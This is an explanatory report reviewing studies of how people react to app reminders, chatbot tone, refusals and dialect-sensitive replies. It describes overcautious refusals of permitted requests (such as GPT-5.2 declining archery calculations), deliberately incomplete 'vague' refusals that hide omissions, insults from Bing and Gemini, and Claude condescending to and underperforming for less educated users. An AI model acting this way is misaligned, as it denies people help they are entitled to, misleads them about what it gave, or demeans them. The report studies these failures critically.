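Shame and disappointment seemed to affect what people did next. After a hard gym session that made no difference to their figures, one user went back to eating biscuit spread from the jar. Another planned an extra trip to the gym after logging lunch, but felt miserable about it. Sheen and colleagues interpret such posts using self-determination theory. Users choose a target weight, but the app sets their daily calories, which leaves them less autonomy. A target they can't meet also makes them feel less competent. One user reported that the app had given them a target of minus 700 calories a day.

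These posts can't establish that fitness apps demotivate people in general, because the researchers deliberately selected negative ones and many were jokes. The filter was also crude. Two of the ten topics consisted of automatic announcements of how much weight someone had lost, probably because the software counted "lost" as a negative word. Sheen and colleagues also cite earlier research by Etkin, which found that measuring an activity made people do more of it but enjoy it less. A fitness app could therefore get people to exercise more while making the exercise less pleasant.

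### Does a kinder tone change what people do?

If harsh reminders put people off, warmer ones might keep them going. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three chatbots that coached people to exercise. Thirteen participants tried the different versions over six weeks, and a text message every 48 hours reminded them to check in. All three used the same language model and coaching plan. One had instructions not to show empathy, another showed whatever empathy the model normally would, and the third looked for remarks such as "I could have done better" and responded to them as a health professional might.

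Participants struggled to tell the chatbot's versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. But their step counts rose more on average with the warmer versions, and their intention to follow the advice improved faster. Fewer people dropped out if they had started with the most empathetic version.

With only 13 people, a few energetic weeks or a spell of bad weather could have produced much of this difference. Still, the difference is a reason not to rely only on what users say they like. The chatbot's warmth was a response to something the person had just told it, unlike a scripted "We miss you!", so the result doesn't suggest that adding such phrases to a notification would get anyone to exercise.

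Warmth may not be essential. Li and colleagues cite a review of 19 trials in which older exercise chatbots, which mostly followed rigid scripts, increased people's walking by an average of 735 steps a day. People evidently tolerate some clumsiness from a coach that helps them.

### Interruptions and breaks

People can object to a reminder's timing even when it is worded well. *FocusBuddy* (2026) describes a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompts office workers to take care of their health. Eight of the pet's 20 users complained about prompts that interrupted their concentration, and one user was prompted while giving a presentation. Users could skip a prompt, but skipping made the pet look sad, which one user said "made a ten-minute delay feel like a penalty".

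The sad pet plays on emotions much as Duolingo's characters do, but to encourage healthy habits. On a scale from 1 to 5, users gave an average of 2.5 to a statement that the pet's demands put them under pressure or stress, and 3.6 to one that they had paid more attention to their health habits. These averages suggest that a little guilt from a cartoon animal is a minor problem for most adults, though they could hide a few people who minded a great deal.

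Advice, like a reminder, can be unwelcome because it interrupts. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), an evaluation of an AI helper for a computer game, four of ten players disliked its interruptions. One complained that it commented on every change before they had finished making it. Players rarely objected to what the helper told them, and several valued its explanations when they had asked for them. The paper compares the helper to Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unrequested help in Microsoft Office.

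The reaction may affect whether people use a system. In the first experiment by Harari and Amir, workers were about a tenth less willing to accept ChatGPT's help when they hadn't requested it. The more an offer made them doubt their competence, the less likely they said they were to use the tool again. These were stated intentions, so they don't show that anyone would stop using it.

People have responded better to other proactive assistants. The one in *ProAgent* (2025) uses sensors to work out what its user is doing, and 85% of its 20 test users reported positively on it. They preferred concrete information, such as an arrival time or a discount, to being asked whether they needed help, which they often found a needless interruption. Unlike an offer of help, an arrival time doesn't suggest that the person might be struggling.

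In *Context-Aware Intelligent Chatbot Framework Leveraging Mobile Sensing* (2025), one user was pleased to get study-break reminders just as their concentration began to fade. Another wanted a snooze button to spend ten more minutes on social media. A third got a message asking about their day exactly as they left the laboratory, and called it "eerily timely and actually comforting".

Some participants in the notification study thought apps already had too much information about them, and one asked for at least a "figment of privacy". A system needs information about users to choose a good moment for a reminder, so making reminders less disruptive may also make them creepier.

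These studies also give some idea of how people might react if a chatbot suggested taking a break from the chat. Timing would matter, since someone halfway through a difficult form would rather finish it. The apparent motive would matter too. In the notification study, a game app asked a participant if they were stressed and suggested a break to play the game, which plainly served the company. A chatbot that suggests leaving the chat should arouse less suspicion.

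But the suggestion could hurt someone who had just confided in the chatbot, much as a friend looking at the clock would. A plain notice outside the conversation, without the word "I", might avoid this because it would seem to come from the app and not from the listener. A company could test this conjecture by comparing the two kinds of notice.

### Reminders for people with failing memory

A good reminder can be much more valuable to someone with memory loss than to someone trying to learn French. *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* (London, Razin and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary voice assistants require users to foresee what they will forget, choose a time and decide what the reminder should say. People with memory loss are losing these abilities, so they could benefit most from an assistant that acts without being asked, which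 is the behaviour that irritates many other people.

London and colleagues imagine a woman in her seventies called Ann, who plans to have breakfast with her daughter before a medical appointment. She then learns that she must fast for twelve hours before the appointment. A calendar would show no conflict, because the two events don't overlap, but a good assistant would warn her about the problem.

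The assistant could avoid mistakes by asking Ann to confirm everything it had understood, but eventually answering the questions would take more effort than the help saved. Ann may also be poorly placed to supervise a machine that is meant to make up for her memory. Nagging therefore results partly from the system's uncertainty. The paper is a philosophical analysis with no data on users, so it doesn't establish how many questions would be too many.

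Helping Ann can also reveal private information about her to other people. She may be happy for her daughter to know about her health but not want other relatives to know. If her daughter can't take her to an appointment, the assistant has to decide how much to tell someone else who could take her.

In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) used short illustrated stories to interview 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs, each made up of a person with memory problems and a relative who cared for them. In one story, Pat assures her son that stopping at a green light was a one-off mistake. A bot then mentions that she also veered onto the shoulder of the road and almost missed a stop sign. The information might save her life, but it contradicts what she has just told her son, and he is there to hear it.

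A 71-year-old woman with memory problems worried that a bot could "rat you out" if her children asked it about her driving. Carers wanted to control what other people learned. One man, whose father had been deeply hurt by losing the ability to manage his own money, wouldn't have wanted a bot to tell everyone about it. Carers also feared that constant alerts would overwhelm them.

People with memory problems were more open to the technology than those who felt healthy. One person with memory problems had run the coffee machine without a pot under it and wouldn't have minded a bot pointing this out. A 69-year-old man thought his children would need to know if he often overspent by mistake. Many of the healthy participants didn't want such help yet, and some feared that accepting it would make dementia more likely. They would probably take a reminder as a sign that someone thought they were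 declining.

Some participants in Chang and colleagues' study thought a machine could be less humiliating than a relative. One woman's 92-year-old mother-in-law kept driving after knocking off about four wing mirrors. The woman thought her mother-in-law might listen to an agent more than to her family, because it would be "like a stranger" and she could put her pride aside. Another participant said an agent would just report what had happened, whereas a son might be trying to take away her freedom. This fits the finding that students in mock interviews made less effort to impress a computer. But the participants were reacting to stories, and people might feel differently after a year of reminders at home.

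Almost all the older adults in the study took several medicines. A designer of reminders for a medicine such as Joan's lithium has to choose how often to repeat an unanswered reminder and when, if ever, to alert somebody else. Too many reminders would annoy Joan if she had already taken the tablet, and her family would learn from an alert that she might be forgetting her tablets.

### What people want instead

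Participants in the notification study most often asked for a neutral tone. About 61% of survey respondents wanted systems to be clear and to the point, and one interviewee wanted the weather forecast without any remarks about what a great day it would be. Many also wanted a machine to "stay in its role" and not act like a friend. But one workshop group thought a casual, fun manner would suit a tutoring program for young children.

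Neutral wording wouldn't have helped the climber, because "73% of your step goal" is already neutral. Nearly half of the survey respondents mentioned circumstances that a system should take into account, such as mood, age, shyness or what the person was doing. A step counter can't detect most of these, but it could report only the number of steps and let the user decide whether that was a good day.

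Participants also wanted to negotiate with systems over problems that they could have resolved with a human in a sentence or two. One observed that people can talk to a friend or partner who reminds them too much, but have no way to tell an app, "please just remind me and that's enough". Another wished they could tell their health app that they were going through an emotional time. A trans respondent's bank app kept using their legal name, which they didn't go by in daily life.

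Users of the water-bottle pet made more specific suggestions, including quiet hours, fewer prompts near a deadline, and a snooze button that didn't affect the pet's mood. Harari and Amir likewise propose letting people postpone an assistant's suggestions or mute them during focused work. The pet's users could already refuse a prompt, but refusing worsened the pet's mood, so a snooze button would give them a real choice only if pressing it had no penalty.

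Deciding who should negotiate is harder when the user has memory loss. In Chang and colleagues' study, healthy older adults wanted to control the agent themselves, while carers wanted control because they felt responsible for what happened. A 70-year-old woman with memory problems suggested settling the matter early. She compared it to making a will, and wanted to put her instructions for the bot in her legal papers while she could still give them.

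## What do people object to in chatbots that answer them?

People who ask a chatbot a question object to what the reply implies about them, for instance that they are panicking or that they asked for a bad reason. Occasionally, the chatbot openly insults them. Unlike people who receive an uninvited reminder, they have little reason to complain about the timing, because they chose the moment and the subject.

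### Comfort for people who were already calm

In early 2026, ChatGPT users complained that the GPT-5.2 Instant model kept trying to soothe them when they only wanted information. It told them to "take a breath" or "stop spiraling", and opened answers by assuring them that they weren't broken. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026), people on Reddit said this made them feel "infantilized", one joked that nobody had ever calmed down because someone told them to, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

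Friendly phrases from a chatbot can be covert slights. Telling someone to take a breath implies that they have lost control. "You're not broken" is worse in one respect, because the user may never have thought they were.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant as a replacement for GPT-5.2 Instant on 3 March 2026. In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the old model could seem "cringe", overbearing and too ready to assume what users felt or intended. It also said that the old model had refused some questions it could have answered safely and had sounded preachy about others. The new model was supposed to refuse less often and leave out the moralising preambles.

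OpenAI published answers from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant to the same questions. One user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then gave the city's gender ratio, long working hours and dating apps as reasons, and added that none of this made the user unlovable. OpenAI praised GPT-5.3 Instant for answering directly, without the "you're not broken" line.

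The improvement is smaller than that suggests, because the new answer still reassures the user. It opens by saying that smart, attractive people struggle with dating in San Francisco too, usually not because something is wrong with them. It later tells the user "You might not be the problem" and ends by saying that this is not a personal failure. But most of the reassurance now concerns people in general, so the user can decide whether it applies to them. The new answer also describes what the user wants from relationships "based on how you talk" about them, and mentions that they are about to move to New York. The printed question doesn't mention the move. If this came from earlier chats, some users would find it thoughtful and others intrusive.

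The answers about archery show a bigger change. A user asked for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant replied that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range, because this could make a weapon more effective. It offered to help with a story, a game or a physics lesson instead, but supplied most of the relevant formulas anyway. GPT-5.3 Instant said yes, asked about the bow and the wind, and estimated that a real arrow would fly at most 200 to 350 metres.

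Archery is an Olympic sport, and the user had given no hint of wanting to hurt anyone, but the old answer treated them as a possible attacker. The dating answer treated its user as fragile. Both replies were based on guesses about the user, and warmer wording would not have helped the archer. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise its new model, so they don't show how often either model behaved this way.

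### Why the model was so cautious

OpenAI had reasons to worry about users in distress. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a New York Times analysis of 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who became convinced he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat thought the man seemed to be having a manic episode with psychotic features, but ChatGPT never pointed this out. Around the same time, OpenAI added a warning about overuse to ChatGPT and said its new model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic.

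Samaa TV connects GPT-5.2's cautious tone with several lawsuits against OpenAI, which alleged that ChatGPT had damaged people's mental health. The connection is plausible, but the reporters inferred it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits or the users they concerned.

Suppose that one in a thousand people who ask why they can't find love is in a crisis. A model that comforts all of them patronises the other 999. That might be worthwhile if the comfort helped the one person a great deal, since the others are mostly just irritated for a moment. But a stock phrase like "take a breath" seems unlikely to do much for someone with mania, and it may teach everyone else to skip the first paragraph of a reply, even when they need it.

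Clinicians deal with the same uncertainty by asking questions. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, a study of people who use language models for mental health support, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten mental health professionals. One said that when a patient mentions suicide, she asks whether they have a plan, whether they have the means to carry it out and whether they have tried before. Her concern rises with each yes. A chatbot could also ask a question before deciding that a user is in danger, although the archer might dislike being asked, too.

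### How the form of a refusal affects people

Even a justified refusal threatens face, because it rejects what someone wants and stops them from doing what they planned. People usually soften a refusal with an apology or an excuse. Researchers have tested whether this softening also matters when a language model refuses.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared a brief denial that gave no reason with three longer styles, labelled factual, diverting and opinionated. One of its two studies covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests restricted by its policies. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and rated it less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

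*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 480 Americans each rated eight chatbot replies. Before each reply, participants read a question and a motive for asking it. One question, for example, was a request for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find material that would offend particular groups. The chatbot then answered fully or refused in one of four ways. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, calculated from the paper's regression results.

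| Reply | Frustrated | Disturbed or hurt | Reply was ethically appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 1.88 | 5.96 |
| Vague answer that doesn't admit to leaving anything out | 3.41 | 2.14 | 5.34 |
| Refusal that offers related information | 4.57 | 2.98 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.61 | 3.08 | 4.51 |
| Flat refusal | 5.15 | 3.46 | 3.60 |

The style of the chatbot's reply affected people's reactions far more than the user's motive did. Even people playing a user with bad intentions preferred a full answer and disliked a flat refusal.

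The middle column is the most relevant to social-interactional harm because it shows how far participants felt personally bothered, hurt or distressed by the way the chatbot handled their request. Flat refusals raised this rating by about one and a half points, to a level still below the middle of the scale, and annoyed participants more than they upset them.

These numbers probably exaggerate how badly people react to a sensible refusal. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that look harmless if you don't know the motive, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" Almost anyone would be annoyed if a chatbot refused to answer these. The participants were also acting out motives that the researchers had given them, and they saw only one reply to each question. A refusal may hurt more when someone has been confiding in a chatbot for an hour.

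### The trouble with hidden refusals

The vague answer did best among the refusals, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a way to protect people without patronising them. But they define a vague answer as one that seems cooperative while being deliberately incomplete. Users who don't notice the omission may think they have the whole answer, and those who do may reasonably feel managed.

Some models already refuse in this way. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) examined how models responded when users asked them to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. Newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly gave replies that implied some cooperation but didn't do what the user asked. When models refused openly, they occasionally told users that the request wasn't useful or "practical". This is arguably more condescending than a plain refusal, because it overrules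 the user's judgment of what is useful to them.

One of the six users Tang and colleagues interviewed had learned to recognise hidden refusals. She found them "distancing" and called them camouflage, because they mixed standard safety phrases into what seemed to be a continuing conversation. Open refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she came to prefer them because she could at least tell what was happening. She also thought hidden refusals might feel gentler to newcomers. If she is right, an experiment with one reply per question would make hidden refusals look better than they are for regular users.

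A chatbot could give a partial answer without being deceptive by explaining the general principles and saying which details it is leaving out. The closest reply Zheng and colleagues tested was the refusal that offered related information. People liked it much less than the vague answer, but it moved away from the question instead of answering part of it. So their experiment doesn't show whether people would mind an honest partial answer.

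### Refusals in the middle of a confidence

Tang and colleagues also surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. Both groups rated the psychological effects of example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, so on average neither group considered the refusals very harmful. The difference is small for a sample of this size. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

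In the interviews, one man described telling a chatbot that he could drink more when he was young and that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He had been making conversation about ageing, and the reply made him wonder whose side the chatbot was on and what would happen to what he had told it. He called such advice infantilising: "I know I can see a doctor. I'm not stupid". Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said, "I can't break curses for you." A disabled user was upset to be told to take a walk outside.

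Like GPT-5.2's answer to the archer, these replies responded to requests that the users hadn't made. Other users objected to refusals even when the chatbot had understood them. One felt ashamed when the chatbot said she was bringing up something inappropriate. Another became angry and sad, as if he were losing a friend. A professional worried that a depressed person would conclude, "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

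But the man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him elsewhere for help, and wished he had listened sooner. The advice was easy for him to follow because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user was afraid to call a crisis line because it might send the police. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care because they considered a chatbot too unpredictable in a crisis. A refusal can therefore hurt someone and still be best for them, which is a reason to keep the refusal but improve its wording.

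Users wanted the chatbot to attribute a refusal to its own limits rather than to their behaviour. One approved of the companion chatbot Replika saying it was still learning how to talk about a topic. This explanation spares the user's feelings, but it would be untrue if the developer had banned the topic. Another user suggested that a chatbot could say it makes mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt the user, which would be a real reason for refusing. Several also wanted the chatbot to check what they meant before it refused.

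### When a refusal becomes a sermon

Moralising means giving moral instruction that nobody asked for. To find out how often refusals judge the person who asked, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 language models. The models declined 77% of the time. A further language model then labelled the reasons they gave:

| Reason for declining | Share of refusals |
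|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The model's rules or policies forbid it | 6% |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% |

The reason given for a refusal affects who takes the blame. A shop assistant who refuses a sale can blame the shop ("I'm not allowed to sell you that") or the customer ("You shouldn't be buying that"). Most of the models' refusals were closer to the second remark. About nine in ten included an explicit no, and none contained a hedge such as "I'm not sure I can". But the models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals, and gave some alternative help in 39%.

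Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 4% at most. OpenAI's refusals also became more critical of the request between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3. This may be consistent with OpenAI's promise to reduce moralising, which mainly concerned questions that the model could safely answer. A model could stop lecturing people who ask about archery and still become sterner with people who ask how to hurt someone.

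Sternness may be appropriate in those cases. One request in the study was for a detailed tutorial on paralysing someone with a knife. Someone who asks for that has little claim to a gentle reply, and calling the request harmful is stating the obvious rather than preaching. Li, Wang and colleagues class a refusal as critical if it includes any explicit statement that the request is wrong, however brief, so many of these refusals may not contain a sermon.

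The results on suicide and self-harm are more worrying. Models expressed the most sympathy on these topics, but around 40% of refusals still presented the request as wrong. People who think about harming themselves are often already ashamed, and UK clinical guidance tells professionals not to judge them. A model can decline to describe a method of suicide without commenting on whether the person should have asked.

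A sympathetic reply can also imply a judgement. In reply to the request about the knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested that anyone with thoughts of harming others should speak to a mental health professional. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that such concern treats the user as mentally ill and may provoke them. The same advice might equally help someone frightened by their own thoughts, though it would probably annoy a novelist researching a fight scene.

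The study analysed only the models' replies, so it can't show whether the newer style hurts people more. Zheng and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and participants in the experiment disliked unexplained refusals most. They found refusals with reasons less frustrating and less hurtful, even though those reasons could include possible harm. People may therefore prefer a chatbot that explains its refusal, even disapprovingly, to one that apologises without explaining.

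### Open insults

The best-known insults came from earlier models. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot argued with a user about what year it was and told them they had "not been a good user". Other users published hostile or threatening replies they had received, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. In November 2024, a student was using Google's Gemini for homework about older adults when it told him he was a burden on society and added "Please die." Google called the reply nonsensical and said it broke the company's rules.

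A case from October 2026 is much less certain. Creative Good's newsletter *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans* describes a video in which a job applicant pranks an AI interviewer by talking gibberish. The interviewer's avatar scowls and says "This is pathetic" and "This is an absolute waste of my time". The newsletter concludes that companies now program machines to show contempt for people, but the video can't support that conclusion. It came from a prankster on social media, and the newsletter neither names the company behind the interviewer nor gives evidence that anybody intended the outburst.

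If the video is genuine, the setting makes the behaviour more serious, because an applicant who needs the job may feel obliged to stay and be polite, while a chatbot user can close the window. An applicant who spoke unclearly because of a stammer or a poor connection could also get the response the prankster was trying to provoke.

Insults of this kind appear to be rare in general-purpose chatbots. A single reply from Gemini made international news, whereas GPT-5.2's soothing phrases were common enough to become memes, as Hall notes in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'*. News coverage is a poor measure of frequency because it favours shocking replies over dull ones, but for the same reason journalists would probably have reported more insults if they had found them. Insults seem to be less rare in companion chatbots, as the abuse in Replika users' posts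 shows.

One insult can do far more damage than one unnecessary "take a breath". "Please die" could be dangerous for someone who is already suicidal, while most people told to breathe are merely annoyed. The harm from refusals varies more. Refusing to answer a question about vaccines is a nuisance, but reproaching someone who has just admitted to self-harm might stop them from telling anyone else. Insults are also easier for developers to judge, because "Please die" is clearly a bad reply.

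### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside the company can override the strictest rules, such as those against helping with terrorism. Users can override the lowest-ranked instructions, called guidelines, without mentioning them. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits it to swear. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

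This is a sensible way to handle tone, because people disagree so much about it. If a user says "just give me the facts", a model that follows the document should drop the comforting remarks unless a stricter rule requires them. The document also recommends asking clarifying questions when the right action depends on the user's intent. An earlier OpenAI summary compares the ideal model to a human assistant of high integrity, who tries to understand the user's goals but also gives critical feedback when appropriate, so a model that avoided condescension by flattering everyone would also fail that standard.

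OpenAI had stated in writing that it wanted to avoid paternalism before people complained about GPT-5.2, so stating the aim was evidently not enough. The same document warns that the models in use don't yet fully reflect it. It also lists three goals that can conflict: empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A phrase like "you should speak to a doctor" can protect OpenAI even when it neither empowers the user nor prevents serious harm. Users seem to notice this. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed described open refusals as "corporate".

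OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarifies how models should relate to teenagers and adds a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The users and professionals in Tang and colleagues' study had asked for something similar. They wanted a chatbot to say what it can't discuss before someone confides in it, much as therapists tell new patients when they would have to break confidentiality.

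People can also adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm in its settings. This should help users who find it gushing, if they know the settings exist. It would help the archer less, because their problem was that the model treated them as if they might be planning to shoot someone.

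## Why does the same behaviour hurt some people more than others?

When someone asks a voice assistant for "Hello" by Lionel Richie and gets "Hello" by Adele, they may laugh or wonder what is wrong with the way they speak. Their reaction probably depends on how often other people have misunderstood them.

Automated systems can hurt some groups more than others for two reasons. A system may treat those groups worse, for instance by mishearing them more often or giving them more patronising answers. Or it may treat everyone alike, but its mistakes remind some people of slights they have experienced all their lives. Developers can remove the first problem by making a system work equally well for everybody, but any remaining mistakes would still hurt some people more.

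### Identical mistakes with different effects

*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) reports an experiment that kept the treatment the same for Black and white participants. The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who often used voice technology, and told them they were helping to improve a new voice assistant. On a video call, each participant made the same everyday requests, such as checking the weather or setting a timer for a pancake. The assistant was fake, and a researcher played its answers in a synthetic voice that sounded like a white American woman, because popular assistants sound like that by default.

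For a random half of the participants, the assistant made five mistakes, an error rate of 35.7%. This is close to the rate that earlier researchers had measured for Black speakers using commercial speech recognition. For the other half, it made one mistake (7.1%). In the first group, the assistant wrongly played Adele, set the timer for 13 seconds instead of 30, and told people three times that it hadn't understood them.

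Participants then filled in questionnaires about how they felt. One measured collective self-esteem, which is how much people value the social groups they belong to. The table compares the group that experienced five mistakes with the group that experienced one.

| Measure | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | Higher | Little difference |
| Self-esteem | Lower | Lower, but by less |
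| Collective self-esteem | Lower | Little difference |
| Positive mood | Lower | Little difference |
| Average rating of the assistant | 4.46, against 5.30 | 5.06, against 4.77 (not a significant difference) |

Black participants gave the more accurate assistant the highest average rating in the experiment, so part of the gap in their ratings may come from pleasant surprise at an assistant that understood nearly everything they said. Wenzel et al. also predicted that errors would make Black participants more anxious, but in their summary of the results they report only a loss of positive feelings.

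They explain the different reactions with two ideas from psychology. Microaggressions are brief, everyday slights against people of colour, intended or not. Being asked to repeat oneself is a common example. Stereotype threat is the strain of being in a situation where a negative stereotype about one's group might apply. Some people stereotype Black Americans as less intelligent or less articulate, so "I don't understand what you are saying" can bring that stereotype to mind even when a machine says it. A white American who hears the same sentence has less reason to connect it with race and can more easily blame the software.

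This explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people a history of being slighted. The difference might come from years of conversations with people, as they suggest, or mainly from years of bad experiences with voice assistants. The assistant's white-sounding voice may have contributed too, and Wenzel et al. propose testing other voices. Each combination of race and error rate had only about 27 people. Participants reported their feelings straight after the call, so it's unclear how long the effects lasted.

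Still, these reactions are hard to dismiss as unusual sensitivity, since they appeared in the average of a whole group. The result also suggests that the two causes make each other worse, because Black users get more errors from speech recognition in ordinary life and each error may hurt them more.

### What people think when a system mishears them

The experiment measured feelings but revealed little about the thoughts behind them. For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), thirty African Americans spent two weeks recording their experiences with voice technology in short videos and written answers. When the technology made errors, 77% felt frustrated, about half felt angry and roughly a third felt anxious.

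Most participants blamed the technology. Nine said that its designers hadn't made it to understand accents or slang, and one described it as "made for the standard middle-aged white American". But five blamed their own speech, for instance because they had talked too fast. The researchers also asked participants which of their personal attributes came to mind after an error. Six mentioned race and six mentioned where they were from.

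Nearly all of them (28 of 30) changed how they spoke to get better results, by avoiding slang or speaking more like a white American. Two thirds said that changing their speech bothered them, and five felt self-conscious. A user can get the right song and still resent having to speak differently to get it, and a company that counted only failed requests would record the exchange as a success.

The study can't show how common these feelings are among African Americans, since Mengesha and colleagues chose people who already believed that voice technology made errors because of how they spoke. It also had no white participants for comparison. It does show that some users take errors as evidence about whom the product is for, which fits the explanation Wenzel et al. later gave.

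Knowing that the software is at fault may not protect people from feeling inadequate. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on how biased speech recognition affects its users, suggests that people can recognise the structural cause of an error and still blame themselves.

Dialect alone doesn't always predict how well speech recognition will work for someone. In tests described by Georgia Tech, it sometimes worked better for women who spoke a minority dialect than for speakers of standard American English. Men of colour, particularly Black and Latino men, seemed most at risk of errors. A developer who checked only the average for each dialect could miss these differences.

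### Condescending replies to dialect

A chatbot may interpret a person's message correctly and still talk down to them, which is a different failure from a voice assistant mishearing someone.

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, tested this with ten varieties of English. They took informal letters, text messages and online posts by native speakers and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model behind ChatGPT, to respond. Native speakers of each variety then rated the responses on five-point scales. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, the average ratings for the other eight varieties were:

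- 15% higher for condescension
- 25% higher for demeaning content
- 19% higher for stereotyping
- 9% worse for comprehension.

Speakers of Jamaican and Singaporean English found the model's replies especially condescending. But raters of the less prestigious varieties also found them about 10% more respectful than other raters did. Fleisig and colleagues suggest this may be because the model answered in standard English, which can sound respectful. The two results are compatible because a reply can be both formally polite and condescending.

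It's hard to tell how much of the gap came from worse replies, because Jamaicans rated the replies to Jamaican English and Americans rated the replies to American English. A Jamaican rater who has often been talked down to might recognise condescension where an American rater would see only a cheerful tone. The original messages also came from different sources, some from letters and others from Reddit. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that tests of this sort can confuse dialect with informality.

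Not everyone was offended. One Jamaican speaker was "kind of impressed" that ChatGPT understood so much patois, and a Nigerian speaker was glad that it responded like people they knew. Asking the model to imitate the writer's dialect didn't solve the problem. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but raters scored them 18% higher for stereotyping. One Singaporean called the exaggerated Singlish in a reply "slightly cringeworthy".

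### Condescending replies to less educated users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 the same questions with different descriptions of the user. They used more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of an invented user, who might be highly educated or have little schooling, and might or might not be a native English speaker.

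All three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately for users with less education or weaker English. Only Claude became noticeably more likely to refuse. It declined almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it told a user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered the same question for other users.

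The researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. Some replies imitated the user's supposed way of talking, as in "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" The 43.74% is a share of refusals, not of all replies. If Claude refused about one question in nine, roughly one reply in twenty to less educated users was a condescending refusal.

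Unlike Fleisig's team, Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged all the replies themselves, so differences between raters can't explain the gap. This makes their study better evidence that a model treated some people worse, though it can't show how those people would have felt.

The biographies were also caricatures, and few people describe their village before asking a science question. But the researchers point out that ChatGPT can remember personal details across conversations. A user who mentions leaving school early while asking for help with a job application might get a simpler answer about chemistry a month later without knowing why. Some people would welcome the simpler answer, but they should be able to choose it.

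### Do current models still do this?

Nobody appears to have repeated either test of condescension on current models. When MIT News described Poole-Dayan and colleagues' work in February 2026, the results still came from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. More recent studies have tested related behaviour:

| Study | What the researchers tested | What they found |
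|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Answers from 34 open-weight models to more and less fluent English | Less fluent requests got lower-quality answers |
| Haq and Saldías | Two open-weight models' replies to users who stated their race or wrote in dialect | Refusals rose when users said they were Black, but not when they wrote in African American English |
| *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* | Replies from GPT-4 and LLaMA to users with different identities | The models refused nobody, but their tone varied |
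| *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes* | Guesses about a speaker's job from 15 pairs of sentences | Claude Haiku chose janitor over software engineer 14 times to 1 for African American English, and 8 to 7 for standard English |

The largest of these is *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026). The researchers had a model translate real Chinese requests for help with writing into English of varying quality. They rated each request from one to four on features such as organisation and spelling. A one-point improvement in one feature raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. That gain is modest, but using a model ten times larger raised quality by only about 0.21. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but a request with poor organisation or a limited vocabulary tended to get an answer with the same weaknesses. This is unhelpful for someone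 who asked because their English was weak, though it isn't condescension.

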